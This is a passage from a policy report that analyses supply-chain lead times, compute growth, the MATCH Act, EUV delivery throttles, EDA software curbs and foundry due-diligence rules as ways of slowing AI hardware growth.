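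The doubling time can also shorten during the delay, in which case total growth comes from adding up the doublings in each period. For example, a year with a 12-month doubling time gives one doubling, and the next 18 months with a six-month doubling time give three more, for a total of four doublings, or 16-fold growth.

Detection is slow partly because public figures on chips come from company accounts. When Epoch AI estimated the growth of new computing capacity in late October 2026, Nvidia's latest accounts ended in July. Epoch AI saw some signs of slowing growth, but they were not statistically significant and could have reflected a lull between chip generations. An acceleration could be just as hard to confirm from a few quarters of data. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, or roughly five months of growth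 at the current pace.

Political decisions have no standard lead time, so an official should try several estimates. The legal stage can include a waiting period, as in the MATCH Act, a US bill on chipmaking equipment. The pipeline delay is easier to estimate because the industry publishes many of its lead times.

### Lead times along the supply chain

Fabs take the longest. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in remarks quoted by the industry news site SemiWiki that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to full output. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, puts construction at two to four years, and sometimes longer. A fab for a new generation of chipmaking technology also requires time to develop that technology, and Wei put the total at five to seven years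 in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

An EUV machine arrives more than a year after the order, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML can build about 65 standard EUV machines this year and plans to add 30% for 2027, partly by shortening its tests (ASML, 2026). Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that many orders were coming in for 2028 and that some customers already wanted to order for 2029 or 2030. If a ban on sales exempted signed orders, new machines could keep arriving for two years or more.

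Once a fab is running, the delays are much shorter. A wafer spends several months there. TSMC held 87 days' worth of inventory in mid-2026, but this is only a loose guide to production time because inventory also includes materials and finished goods. Packaging adds some weeks, or more when there is a queue. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity was described as "tight but easing" in a source cited by CNAS, but a shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. Epoch AI assumes that chips take about one quarter to be installed after delivery.

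### Choosing a doubling time

The current doubling time depends on what one counts. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, and that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. A later analysis, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, found that raw compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold on an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

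Over 30 months, those last two rates would produce 11-fold and 45-fold growth. An official mainly worried about how many AI researchers the world's chips could run should consider the faster rate as well as the slower one.

For raw compute, however, an official cannot simply assume a doubling time of six months or less, because fabs have to make the chips. If compute is to grow 32-fold in 30 months at a steady rate, the compute that fabs produce each month must also grow 32-fold. Better chips could provide part of this growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per chip in the leading systems rose 1.6-fold a year, or 3.2-fold over 30 months. A more cautious projection, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, assumes 1.35-fold a year, or 2.1-fold over the same period. The number of chips produced each month would therefore have to rise 10- to 15-fold.

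Existing fabs cannot supply anything close to a tenfold increase in AI chips. AI companies used to get more chips by outbidding smartphone makers for TSMC's capacity, but CNAS reports that AI demand is now reaching the total capacity of some production lines. Use of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines rose from about 70% in early 2025 to around 100% by the end of the year. High-performance computing already brings in about two thirds of TSMC's revenue, so taking over all of TSMC's other business would expand it by only about half. AI chips are only part of that category, so their production could grow somewhat more than that, but nowhere near tenfold.

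A fab begun at the first warning sign would take three to five years to reach full output. Within 30 months, the extra chips would have to come mostly from plants already under way. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* lists three such plants for 3-nanometre chips, with volume production due in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half of that year, and in Japan in 2028. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips, which adds 3-nanometre capacity sooner than a new plant would but reduces 5-nanometre capacity.

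A leap in chip design could expand compute quickly despite the shortage of fabs. If the stock of compute doubles every year, the past year's production makes up half of it. Producing the same number of chips, each ten times as powerful, would then add five times the existing stock in a year without any new fabs. Chips have so far improved 1.6-fold a year, with no sign of such a leap.

AI could also shorten fab construction, and Forethought expects developers to try this as the quicker ways to improve AI run out. Until construction times fall or chips start to improve much faster, raw compute is unlikely to double much faster than it does now, every seven to nine months, though much shorter doubling times are still useful for stress-testing a policy. Growth could even slow as AI companies run out of wafers to take from other buyers.

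### Stock and flow

The stock is all the compute in service, and the flow is the new compute that arrives in a given period. If the stock doubles every year, half of it is less than a year old and three quarters is less than two years old. If it grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70% is less than a year old. So if a measure takes an extra year to act, more compute can enter service during that year than existed when officials first saw the need for the measure.

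Halting chip production would not reduce the existing stock of computing power, and the amount in use would keep growing for a while as data centres installed chips already sold. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used in 2023 and 2024, and that the equivalent of about 16 million was running. If production had stopped then, installing the rest would still have raised the computing power in use by a quarter. Half-finished wafers would have added more unless the halt covered them too.

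After that, the stock would shrink only as chips wore out or became too costly to run. Epoch AI says AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the figure is disputed. If every chip lasted six years and the stock had doubled each year before the halt, only an eighth of the compute would be gone after three years, and half after five. According to Epoch AI, a generation of Nvidia chips has typically fallen below half of the company's total installed compute about four years after its introduction. But that happened because newer, faster chips were being added, which a halt in production would prevent.

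The same arithmetic applies to safeguards built into new chips, such as a feature that reports a chip's location. If every new chip had the feature and the stock kept doubling yearly, half the stock would have it after one year and three quarters after two. If production stopped, the share would rise only as chips without the feature wore out.

### Comparing the measures

The delays in this table are rough estimates based on the lead times above. They run from the day a rule takes effect, so the total delay also includes time for detection, decision and legislation.

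| Measure | Typical delay | Reach | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment: stop deliveries of lithography machines | 1.5 to 3 years, or longer if signed orders are exempt | Future capacity of fabs that need the machines; installed machines keep running | Slow, because machines take over a year to arrive and fabs then have to ramp up |
| Design: deny design software or foundry access for new AI chips | 1 to 2 years | Quality of future chips; fabs can still print older designs | Fairly quick, but designers have lost the time |
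| Fab construction: stop new projects | 3 to 5 years, or less if half-built fabs must stop too | Growth in chip numbers beyond existing and half-built fabs | Slow, with 3 to 5 years to make up |
| Output: limit the wafers that fabs start for AI chips | 6 to 9 months | All new AI chips from the fabs covered | Months, if staff and machines stay ready |
| Chip transfers: block sales or exports | About 3 months | Who receives new chips, with little effect on the total | Quick for new sales, but delivered chips are hard to recover |
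| Chip use: limit the training or running of AI | Days to weeks at known data centres | Old and new chips at the sites covered | Almost immediate |

The estimate for equipment controls is based on how long a blocked machine would have taken to add to the supply of running chips. The machine would have needed one to two years to reach full output, several months to produce finished wafers, and about another quarter before the resulting chips were running. The estimate for design bans is based on Jalapeño's schedule, which has first deployment about 13 months after tape-out and most of the supply after about 25 months. An established designer such as Nvidia might move faster, so a ban on its new designs could take effect sooner.

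Blocking transfers acts quickly, but mostly changes who gets the chips. In March 2026, uncertainty over the rules stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and CNAS reports that Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which had confirmed orders from American companies. This was a success for a government trying to keep chips from one country, but it did very little to slow the world's hardware loop and may even have put the same wafers into more powerful chips. The case also shows that companies can respond before a rule is final, although buyers who expect a ban have an incentive to stock up before it starts.

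Measures far upstream take a long time to act, but their effects last. If a government stops a fab and later changes its mind, replacing the lost capacity takes years. This makes mistakes slow to correct, but it also slows breakout, since a country that leaves an agreement cannot quickly build what it gave up. An operator can comply with limits on chip use within days, but it can return to full use just as quickly because all the chips are still in place.

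Limits on use also have to cover many chips with different owners. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, so a rule for those three developers alone would probably have missed at least three quarters of the compute. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States, according to Epoch AI. A US rule on chip use could therefore cover most of that compute without any foreign government's consent, though not the roughly 10% in China.

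A limit on use also takes longer to start if the technology for it does not exist yet. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) gave high readiness ratings to controls applied to a whole data centre and low ratings to controls built into chips or run as software. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that favours a halt to advanced AI development. A limit that relies on new chip features is a slow measure, because engineers have to develop the features and data centres then have to install the chips.

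Their ratings for production show a similar difference. They rate the technology for verifiably shutting down a fab as ready, since satellite images and electricity use can show whether it is running. They give only a moderate readiness rating to inspections of a working fab, which could check, for instance, that it makes no more chips than permitted. A complete halt could therefore start sooner than a partial limit, even though it would be harder to agree on.

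Barnett and colleagues suggest that a moratorium on new chips might delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly without limits on existing chips or algorithmic research. This looks optimistic. They cite a forecast that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years, which a moratorium would prevent. But if algorithmic efficiency kept improving threefold a year, the estimate used by Cunningham and colleagues, existing chips could do nine times as much useful work after two years. Software progress would probably slow somewhat, because researchers need chips for experiments and could not count on getting more. But the compute required for a given capability would keep falling, and no hardware measure can reverse software gains already running on installed chips. A limit on chip use would restrict how much those chips run, but better software would still increase the work they do in the hours allowed.

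## Controlling chipmaking equipment, parts and service

An equipment control bars a fab from buying machines it needs, or requires a government's permission for the sale. It can also cover the spare parts and repairs that keep installed machines running. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have used such controls against China since 2019, and in early December 2026 the US Congress was close to enacting a stricter version. These controls aim to hold back a rival country. To slow the whole hardware loop, governments would have to apply them to TSMC and other allied chipmakers as well.

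### How a control reaches a machine

Export controls start with a list of machines described by their technical traits. For a lithography machine, one such trait is overlay, or how accurately it lines up each printed layer with the one beneath. Exporting a listed machine requires a licence. Under a policy of denial, officials refuse the application. Under a presumption of denial, they lean towards refusal, but the applicant can try to persuade them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they start without leaning either way.

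A list of controlled machines leaves gaps, because a fab can often use a machine just below the threshold instead. Governments therefore also regulate who uses the machines and for what. The US Entity List names companies that exporters may supply only with a licence. Other US rules apply to any Chinese fab that does advanced work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, that means making processors more advanced than the 16/14-nanometre generation, DRAM below 18 nanometres, or flash memory with 128 or more layers.

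A company can get around rules that restrict sales only to advanced plants by buying a machine for an older plant and later moving it to an advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that supporters of tighter controls want to cover whole companies for this reason.

American controls also reach machines built abroad, partly through the foreign direct product rule. The de minimis rule covers foreign goods in which controlled American parts exceed a set share of the value. If Washington sets that share at zero, a single controlled part is enough to bring a machine under the rule. Almost every advanced machine contains some American technology. ASML's light sources, for example, come from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego. A company that defies the rules risks fines, seizure of assets and the loss of American supplies,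 according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

Controls on service affect machines that a fab already owns. Toolmakers keep engineers at their customers' fabs full time to calibrate machines, swap worn parts and prevent breakdowns. Toolmakers also install software updates and solve problems remotely, so a rule that covered only on-site work would miss much of the service they provide.

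### From one licence to a countrywide ban

In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in the same year, SMIC in 2020 and the flash-memory maker YMTC in 2022. In October 2022 it also barred American companies and citizens from supplying or supporting Chinese fabs that make advanced chips.

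Chinese fabs could still buy many Dutch and Japanese machines. In July 2023 Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of equipment. That September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV immersion machines, which hold a film of water between lens and wafer to print finer lines. The Dutch added two older models a year later. The last substantive American update, in December 2024, widened the foreign direct product rule for equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan.

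The three countries still differ on service. American toolmakers are barred from servicing advanced Chinese fabs, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can service even those known to make advanced chips. ChinaTalk reports that such work brings in as much as 25% of some companies' income.

In April 2026, members of both parties in the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, to close these gaps. It would combine a ban on certain machines with a ban on certain customers.

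The machine ban covers every DUV immersion machine bound for anywhere in China, regardless of its overlay accuracy. This removes the incentive to sell models just below a threshold. The original text also listed tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections inside stacked memory. China needs these tools to make its own HBM, so they may matter as much as lithography for AI chips. The ban exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as the large memory plants of Samsung and SK hynix.

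The customer ban covers SMIC, Huawei, YMTC, the DRAM maker CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong. It applies to any facility that these companies own, direct or once owned, so it would automatically cover a new subsidiary. It also covers Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, which would lose access to foreign components for their own machines.

Allied governments would have a fixed period to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on their companies' machines. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has the same structure but puts more weight on positive incentives for allies.

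The House sponsors soon softened their text. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported on 16 April that a scaled-back draft kept the countrywide restriction on immersion machines but dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etch tools. These tools cut deep, narrow holes in a chilled wafer and come mainly from Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. US rules already restrict them for advanced fabs, which limited what China gained from the change.

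The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) then gave allies more time and loosened the licensing terms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

| Provision | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee text, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
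| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences to supply the covered fabs | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Service at those fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no set policy of denial |

In June the bill's House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, proposed adding the measure to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the 240 days and the 60-day extension.

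By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the defence act for 2027. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Her unnamed sources said the bill had changed little, except that it would require toolmakers to get American permission for servicing instead of banning it outright. Congress had not yet passed the defence act.

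If the president signs the bill at the end of December, allies would have until late May 2027 under the 150-day version, or until late October under the 240-day version with its full extension. The earlier estimate was that equipment controls mainly reduce chip output 1.5 to 3 years after a rule takes effect. By that estimate, the ban on new machines would mainly reduce Chinese output between late 2028 and late 2030.

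All three House texts lapse after five years, so ChinaTalk overstates the case when it describes the controls as nearly permanent once they are in law. Until then, however, no president could drop the controls without Congress.

### What Chinese fabs have done with the machines they have

ASML's sales figures suggest that Chinese companies bought heavily while they could. China's share of ASML's net sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024, according to the company's annual accounts. The share was 29.1% in 2025, and ASML expects about 20% in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If China's share had stayed at 14%, ASML would have sold almost €10 billion less there in 2023 and 2024 combined.

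Stockpiling explains only part of the increase. ASML was also filling old Chinese orders while other customers delayed theirs, and many of the machines went to fabs that make older kinds of chips. CXMT and YMTC reportedly stocked up on tools, but neither publishes an inventory, so outsiders cannot tell how long the supplies would last.

The installed machines matter because even a small share of them could support large-scale production of advanced chips. According to press reports, China has more than 300 ASML machines. Suppose 30 of them are immersion machines working on 7-nanometre chips. If each prints 3,000 wafer layers a day for 350 days a year, and each wafer needs 40 of these layers, they could produce about 65,000 wafers a month. A ban on new machines would not reduce that number, although limits on other equipment and yield would.

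SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips on immersion machines of ASML's NXT:2000i class, according to Tom's Hardware. These machines cannot print the finest lines in one exposure, so SMIC splits a pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, reported in December 2025 that SMIC had made a Huawei phone chip with a process one step more advanced than its 7-nanometre process. The new process still packs transistors less densely than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

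Repeated exposure is expensive. If ten layers each need four exposures instead of one, the wafer goes through the machine 30 extra times. If each extra exposure spoils 1% of the chips, only 74% survive, before counting any other defects. The extra passes also take up machine time that could have gone to other wafers. The controls have therefore raised the cost of advanced chips in China and limited their number, but have not stopped production.

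China's own lithography machines are much further behind. The Shanghai company SMEE has an immersion machine, the SSA/800-10W, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that any fab uses it in production. In the most detailed account of China's EUV work, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A commercial machine would also have to run reliably all day, so dependable production could take longer.

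ChinaTalk judges Chinese tools for etching and depositing thin films to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may process fewer wafers and be hard to produce in sufficient numbers. An export ban on foreign versions of these tools would delay China less than a ban on lithography machines.

### Withholding repairs

A ban on service is the only equipment control that could reduce the output of existing fabs within months. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all advanced machines would stop within a year without engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, thought the original MATCH bill would make maintenance nearly impossible and could freeze China's advanced capacity at its present level, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*.

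ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop, because most of the engineers are local. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire them in China, and toolmakers also often use subcontractors. These people could keep repairing the same machines for a new employer. The specialists ASML sends from abroad for some jobs would be harder to replace.

Spare parts are probably the tighter constraint. A DUV machine uses up its laser light source, and replacements usually come from Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. The committee's text directs US agencies to consider controls on DUV light sources, optics and lasers. Such controls could cut off this supply. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might then supply substitutes, and unauthorised dealers already trade in parts for many tools.

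The outcome depends on how many failures Chinese engineers can fix. If 10% of working machines broke down each month and could not be fixed, 28% would still be running after a year. At 2% a month, 78% would. No public data show which rate is closer to the truth, so the claim that the fabs would stop within a year is too uncertain to base a policy on.

The softer rule in the December version may be more useful than a ban. If toolmakers need a licence for each service contract, US officials could allow safety repairs and refuse upgrades, then tighten or relax the terms as events require. The threat of a full cut-off is most useful before it is carried out, because Chinese fabs would respond to one by training their own service teams and finding their own parts, and a second cut-off would then have much less effect.

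Advance notice also weakens the measure, because spare parts are easier to store than whole machines and a fab with five to ten months' warning could build up a large stock. All versions of the bill allow an extension only if officials report what they have done to prevent stockpiling, but none specifies how to prevent it.

### The dispute with the Netherlands

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States controlling other countries' exports. A foreign ministry spokesperson called this "unacceptable between partners" in remarks to Politico, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). The trade minister told parliament in June that the Netherlands shares the concern about advanced chips but prefers to assess each licence application separately. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said on a visit to Beijing in November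 that his government was working to stop the bill.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. The company also has a commercial interest. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk as high as $9 billion. That is probably a worst case, because it is close to everything ASML would sell in China at a 20% share, and fabs outside the five named companies could still buy simpler, non-immersion machines.

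European critics also see a double standard, since Washington wanted to block sales of Dutch machines to China while letting American companies sell some AI chips there. Congress has partly addressed this by attaching limits on chip sales to the same defence act. The Netherlands must also consider possible Chinese retaliation. Under regulations issued in April, Chinese authorities can freeze the assets of foreign companies that help apply another country's export laws, and ASML has warned investors that it could face conflicting legal duties.

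The sponsors reply that the current arrangement is unfair and leaves China a way around the controls. American companies have given up business that their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without allied tools China could not make its own advanced chips and probably would not be able to for years. SMIC's output shows that his claim is overstated for the machines China already has. It is more plausible for EUV, and for any expansion that needs many more immersion machines.

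The sponsors' better reply to Dassen's argument is that they want to withhold tools China cannot build for itself, a principle set out in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese tool counts as comparable if advanced chipmakers outside China would be as willing to use it in mass production as the market leader's product. By that test, a ban on immersion machines is easy to defend, but a broad ban on etching tools is not. However, the original House bill applies its version of the test as of the day the law takes effect, and the minimum list would keep immersion machines controlled even if China caught up sooner.

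### A control aimed at the slower loop

The MATCH Act restricts China, the country least likely to close the hardware loop first. OpenAI sent its Jalapeño chip to a foundry that these controls don't cover, as Nvidia and Google do with their chips. Judging by China's share of AI compute sold so far, stopping every new AI chip there would remove perhaps a tenth of the world's new compute.

The net effect could be smaller still because ASML has a long queue of orders. When it cannot sell an immersion machine in China, it can offer the production slot to another customer, much as Nvidia did with its H200 capacity. A government that judged these controls only by Chinese output could think it was slowing AI hardware while production elsewhere grew faster.

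The controls could still indirectly help an agreement to limit AI chips in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Such an agreement would be easier to accept if China could not quickly overtake its members, and the controls lengthen the time China would need to do so. But they also give China a reason to distrust any proposal for joint limits, since China would enter the talks with less capacity and little prospect of catching up.

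### What a general throttle would take

ASML could in principle limit every chipmaker's output of advanced chips by delivering fewer EUV machines. It makes fewer than a hundred standard machines a year, so governments could count deliveries more easily than almost anything else in the chip industry.

ASML's newest standard model can expose about 220 wafers an hour under favourable conditions. Fabs get much less from it because they use stronger doses of light and stop for maintenance. Suppose a machine prints 600,000 wafer layers a year, or about 1,700 a day. The rest of the estimate runs as follows:

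- A wafer of 3-nanometre AI chips needs about 20 EUV layers, so one machine can handle 30,000 wafers a year.
- A wafer holds about 60 of the largest chips. If 70% work and each processor uses two, it yields 21 processors, and the machine prints enough for about 630,000 a year.
- Each processor also needs HBM. If its 96 memory chips take up a quarter of a DRAM wafer, and that wafer has four EUV layers, the memory uses as much EUV time as the processor does.

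With memory included, one EUV machine supports about 300,000 finished processors a year. The number could easily be half or twice that, because yields, chip designs and EUV use in memory all vary. ASML's 65 standard machines for 2026 could support about 20 million processors a year if they printed nothing else. Each processor has more than twice the computing power of an H100. Once installed, these machines could add twice as much compute each year as chip companies had sold in total by the end of 2025, if packaging, memory and power kept up.

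Restricting deliveries of new machines would take effect slowly, however. ASML sold roughly 300 EUV machines from 2018 to 2025, so customers should have about 365 by the end of 2026. With its planned 30% increase in deliveries, ASML would add about 85 in 2027, expanding the total by 23%. If governments halved those deliveries, the total would still grow by 12%. The undelivered machines would have supported up to 13 million processors a year, mostly from 2029 onwards.

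Chipmakers could also move existing machines from phone and computer chips to AI chips. If AI processors and their memory now take 40% of the world's EUV machine time, their production could grow to two and a half times its current level without new machines. Some of the remaining capacity is in fabs unsuited to making them, but AI companies can outbid most other buyers. Phone and laptop makers would therefore run short of chips first, unless governments also capped how many AI chips fabs could make.

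For a throttle to work, the licensing governments would have to treat TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and Intel as they now treat Chinese buyers. They would also need to set the quota in wafer layers per day instead of machines, because ASML keeps raising the speed of each model and upgrades older ones at customers' fabs. The quota would have to cover those upgrades and also immersion DUV machines from both ASML and Nikon, because a fab that could not get EUV machines would otherwise have a reason to copy SMIC and expose each layer several times with DUV.

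The Netherlands could start a throttle alone, since ASML exports from Dutch territory. The United States and Germany also have a say through Cymer's light sources and Zeiss's mirrors. Taiwan and South Korea would bear most of the loss but have less power to prevent it, so they would probably demand compensation or a part in setting the quota. The MATCH Act gives no authority for a throttle, because it applies only to countries of concern such as China and Russia. Its demand that allies follow American rules has already caused a serious dispute over a market worth about a fifth of ASML's sales, and a throttle would affect most of the rest.

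### One supply chain or two

Every option that relies on ASML works only as long as advanced chipmaking depends on the company. Dassen's warning therefore matters to anyone who wants to control the loop later, whatever they think of ASML's profits. If China builds a complete supply chain of its own, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States can no longer slow world production by themselves.

China wanted its own supply chain long before 2019 and had already spent heavily on it. Foreign machines helped Chinese chipmakers grow but took customers away from Chinese toolmakers, since a fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to struggle with an SMEE machine. An export ban gives SMEE those customers and the practice that comes with them. It also cuts off toolmakers' access to foreign parts, which the MATCH Act would do deliberately by covering Chinese toolmakers. The gain in customers probably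 matters more for etching tools, because the Chinese products already work, but in lithography the loss of lenses, lasers and expert help probably outweighs it, at least for several years.

The balance also depends on when AI starts to accelerate chip production. If this happens before 2030, China is unlikely to have many EUV machines of its own, and the controls will have kept the supply chain concentrated during the years that matter most. If it happens in the late 2030s, today's bans may have helped create a second supplier by then. A government unsure of the timing has good reason to keep the ban on EUV, where China is furthest behind. The case for broad bans on etching and deposition tools is much weaker, because China can replace these soonest.

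## Controlling design software and access to foundries

A better chip design adds computing power without new machines, because existing fabs can make it in place of the old one. Equipment limits therefore do little to slow the chip technology loop, and a government that wants to slow it has to act on designs before they are manufactured. The United States tried this in two ways in 2025. It cut Chinese customers off from design software for about six weeks, and it began requiring foundries to check more closely who is behind an order. Both measures target China, but officials could adapt the foundry requirement to the loop as a whole.

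### Three gates before the wafer

The first point of control is EDA software. A vendor can cut off a customer by refusing to sell the software or to renew the licence keys it needs to run. A customer with valid keys can usually continue designing chips until the keys expire.

Chip design software cannot produce a manufacturable layout without a process design kit, the foundry's description of one of its manufacturing processes. The kit sets out how narrow and close together lines can be and how transistors behave at different voltages and temperatures. These values come from measurements on the foundry's wafers. A kit for TSMC's process does not work for Samsung's, so a designer who loses access to one foundry must redo much of the physical design to use another. Foundries share kits under confidentiality agreements, but they cannot take back what a customer has already copied.

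Finally, the foundry has to accept the order and reserve capacity for it. Of the three gates, only this one can stop a design finished before a rule took effect. It is also the hardest to get around, since a designer can copy software and files but not a fab.

### Six weeks without design software

The US curbs on EDA software began with letters to individual companies. Siemens received one dated 23 May 2025 (Ma and Zhong, *US lifts chip design export curbs on China*, 2025), and Synopsys received one on 29 May. Siemens, Synopsys and Cadence together hold more than 70% of China's EDA market (MLex, *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software*, 2025). Smaller vendors also had to apply for licences.

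Hawkins reports in *US lifts chip design software curbs on China in trade deal* that the White House imposed the curbs in response to Chinese limits on rare earth exports. Officials gave the companies little detail about what they could still sell. Companies use EDA software to design everything from Nvidia's processors to simple parts that regulate power, so the curbs affected far more than AI chips. Barely two weeks later, a senior White House adviser said that Washington might ease some semiconductor controls. In the trade deal that followed, the United States agreed to allow shipments of EDA software, ethane and jet engines once China sped up its export approvals for critical minerals.

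Synopsys (2025) announced on 2 July that the Commerce Department had withdrawn the restrictions with immediate effect, 34 days after the department's letter arrived. Siemens restored full access, and the other two companies began to do the same. An older, narrower rule remained in force. Since August 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send China software for designing gate-all-around transistors, a type used in the newest chips.

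The episode shows that a government can cut off access to chip design software almost overnight. The letters needed no new law or notice period, whereas the MATCH Act would give allies months to act. But the letters probably had almost no effect on chip supply. Jalapeño took about 16 months from first hires to tape-out, and the 34-day cutoff equals 7% of that time. A Chinese team with working software might have lost even less time.

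The curbs were more successful as a bargaining counter, though nobody can separate their effect from that of the ethane and jet engine restrictions. Hawkins reports that some officials were relieved to give up the EDA software controls and keep the limits on Nvidia's chips, which they considered more important. Others saw EDA controls as important in themselves. China also achieved a long-standing aim by getting Washington to bargain over export controls, which it had previously treated as non-negotiable.

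A government cannot easily use the same control both to bargain and to set a lasting limit. If China expects the next EDA ban to end in another deal, it has less reason to change its chip plans, but every ban gives Chinese designers a reason to invest in domestic software. A ban meant to slow the loop would have to last at least one design cycle, so it would need a firmer basis than a letter that officials can withdraw within weeks.

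### What TSMC's customer checks missed

US rules barred TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei. TSMC nevertheless made chips for the Chinese designer Sophgo that turned out to be processors for Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote in August 2026 that Huawei had obtained millions of dies, the chips cut from a wafer, through Sophgo, which he called a front company. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei when the case became public in 2024.

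At about 60 of the largest dies per wafer, two million dies would fill more than 30,000 wafers, far too many to pass for a prototype run. An outside firm, TechInsights, discovered the production when it took apart an Ascend chip and found a die made by TSMC.

Three months later, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule that explained why such checks fail, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Controls on AI chips depended on performance, which the foundry often could not verify. A design file does not readily reveal how fast the finished chip will be, and a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the file. The main warning sign was a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance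 limit.

Packaging could also hide the purpose of an order. A customer could order dies just below the warning level and have another company combine them into a controlled product. The foundry would not see the memory or the final transistor count, and even a careful check of the customer's name and address would not reveal the order's purpose.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The rule of January 2025 reversed the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip it makes for another company at the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer is a data-centre AI chip, which needs a licence. The original text gave it three ways to overcome that presumption:

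- The designer is on a US list of approved companies or qualifies as "authorised".
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and confirms that the transistor count is below the limit.
- A packager on a second US list confirms the count.

The limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a package without high-bandwidth memory may have up to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. The count covers the whole package, so a designer cannot stay under the limit by splitting a large processor into smaller dies and joining them later.

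The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, as well as Boeing and the payments company Block. The list of approved packagers had 24. Authorised designers were mostly smaller companies based in Taiwan or allied countries that agreed to let the foundry pass their details to the US government. From 13 April 2026 they also had to apply for approved status, and their authorisation lasted 180 days after they applied.

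For authorised designers, the foundry sends a quarterly report listing each product and the quantity sold. The report also covers warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be overpaying. Reports arrive up to a month after the quarter ends, so officials may not learn of a sale made on the first day of the quarter until four months later. In January 2025, the bureau also added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, partly because of the risk of diversion to Huawei that WilmerHale describes in *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

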